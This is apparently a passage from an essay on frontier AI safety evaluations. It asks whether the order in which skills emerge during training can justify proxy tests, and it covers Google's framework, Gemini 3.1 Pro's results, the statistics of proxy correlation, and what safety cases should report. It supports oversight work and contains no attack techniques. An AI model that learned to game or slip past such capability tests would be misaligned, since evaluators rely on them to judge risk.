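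Google justifies its choice of tests mainly by threat modelling and expert judgement, not learning order. For cyber risk, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked specialists to estimate the cost of each phase. It also tests several versions of a model during development, and the 2026 framework provides for testing checkpoints after post-training. These tests might allow a limited study of learning order, but they would miss most of the skills that emerge in pretraining.

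A model can also fall short of a critical level because it is unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached no new alert thresholds. Google reported gains on the tests for AI research and misalignment but said the model was inconsistent, and Mowshowitz complains that Google gave few details. A model too inconsistent for a researcher who needs dependable work could still help an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

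### Strict and predictive standards

The strict standard that Goemans and colleagues set for proxies differs from the predictive standard in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which gives an R² above 0.25 as an example. Researchers would use proxies to predict uplift, the ratio of what people achieve with an AI system to what they achieve without it.

An R² of 0.25 allows many exceptions. Suppose scores on the proxy and the dangerous task both follow bell curves, and a model is dangerous if it scores in the top 20 per cent on the dangerous task. The pass mark on the proxy is again set so that 70 per cent of the non-dangerous models fail.

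| R² between proxy and dangerous task | Capable models that fail the proxy | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 53% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 1.5% |

A proxy that barely meets the standard would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. Reducing q to 4 per cent would require an R² of about 0.75, and even that would not meet the strict standard, which allows no exceptions that matter.

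The framework's appendix recommends a lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.06 and would leave the estimate at 16 per cent. It also gives a formula for the chance that a proxy reaches this correlation, given how similar the two tasks are. With its illustrative values, a similarity of 0.78 gives a chance of 88 per cent, but a similarity of zero still gives 68 per cent. These values would therefore hardly help anyone reject a bad proxy.

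The predictive standard is suited to deciding which models to examine first. Trials with human participants are slow, so the framework suggests using benchmark scores to estimate the uplift from each new model, then running a full trial if the estimate passes a set limit. A moderately accurate proxy can help with that decision, but it can't show that a low-scoring model is safe.

Learning order could provide evidence under either standard. A strong correlation between the emergence times of two skills across many runs would help show that one predicts the other. For the strict standard, the inversions matter more than this correlation.

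### What a safety case should report

A developer who cites learning order should give reviewers enough detail to calculate the effect on the risk estimate themselves. The safety case should include:

1. **The exact claim.** This means the easier task, the harder task and the class of models covered, including any fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding that users could add.
2. **How the developer chose the tasks.** It should record the pairs before the training run and report every pair it tested. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that AI safety institutes keep a secure register for plans that would be dangerous to publish.
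3. **The conditions of testing.** Reviewers need the thresholds, the number of questions, the spacing of the checkpoints, and the prompts and training used for elicitation at each one.
4. **All the outcomes.** The developer should count inversions, ties and tasks never learned separately, give a placebo rate for comparison, and say how long each inversion lasted.
5. **The number of independent runs.** A report of "no exceptions" should come with an upper limit on their frequency. If the true rate is 4 per cent, a developer needs 74 independent capable models for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one exception.
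6. **Attempts to refute the claim.** These should include training a model on the harder task alone and supplying the missing skill through a tool.
7. **The effect on the estimate.** The developer should state the chance of danger before and after the failed proxy, for a range of plausible values of q.
8. **When the claim lapses.** New reinforcement learning, a new tool or better scaffolding should trigger another test.

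Under its 2026 framework, Google reassesses a later version of a model if meaningful new capabilities could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Changes outside the model are easy to overlook. A new tool can supply a missing skill without changing the model's weights, so a developer who relies on the absence of that skill should reassess the whole system whenever the tools change.

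Attempts to refute the claim deserve the most weight. Many training runs may show skills appearing in the expected order, but all of them may reflect the same text statistics. A serious attempt to teach the harder skill without the easier one could reveal an exception that ordinary training would never produce. Independent reviewers should be able to try this themselves, so the developer has to give them access to the checkpoints as well as the scores.
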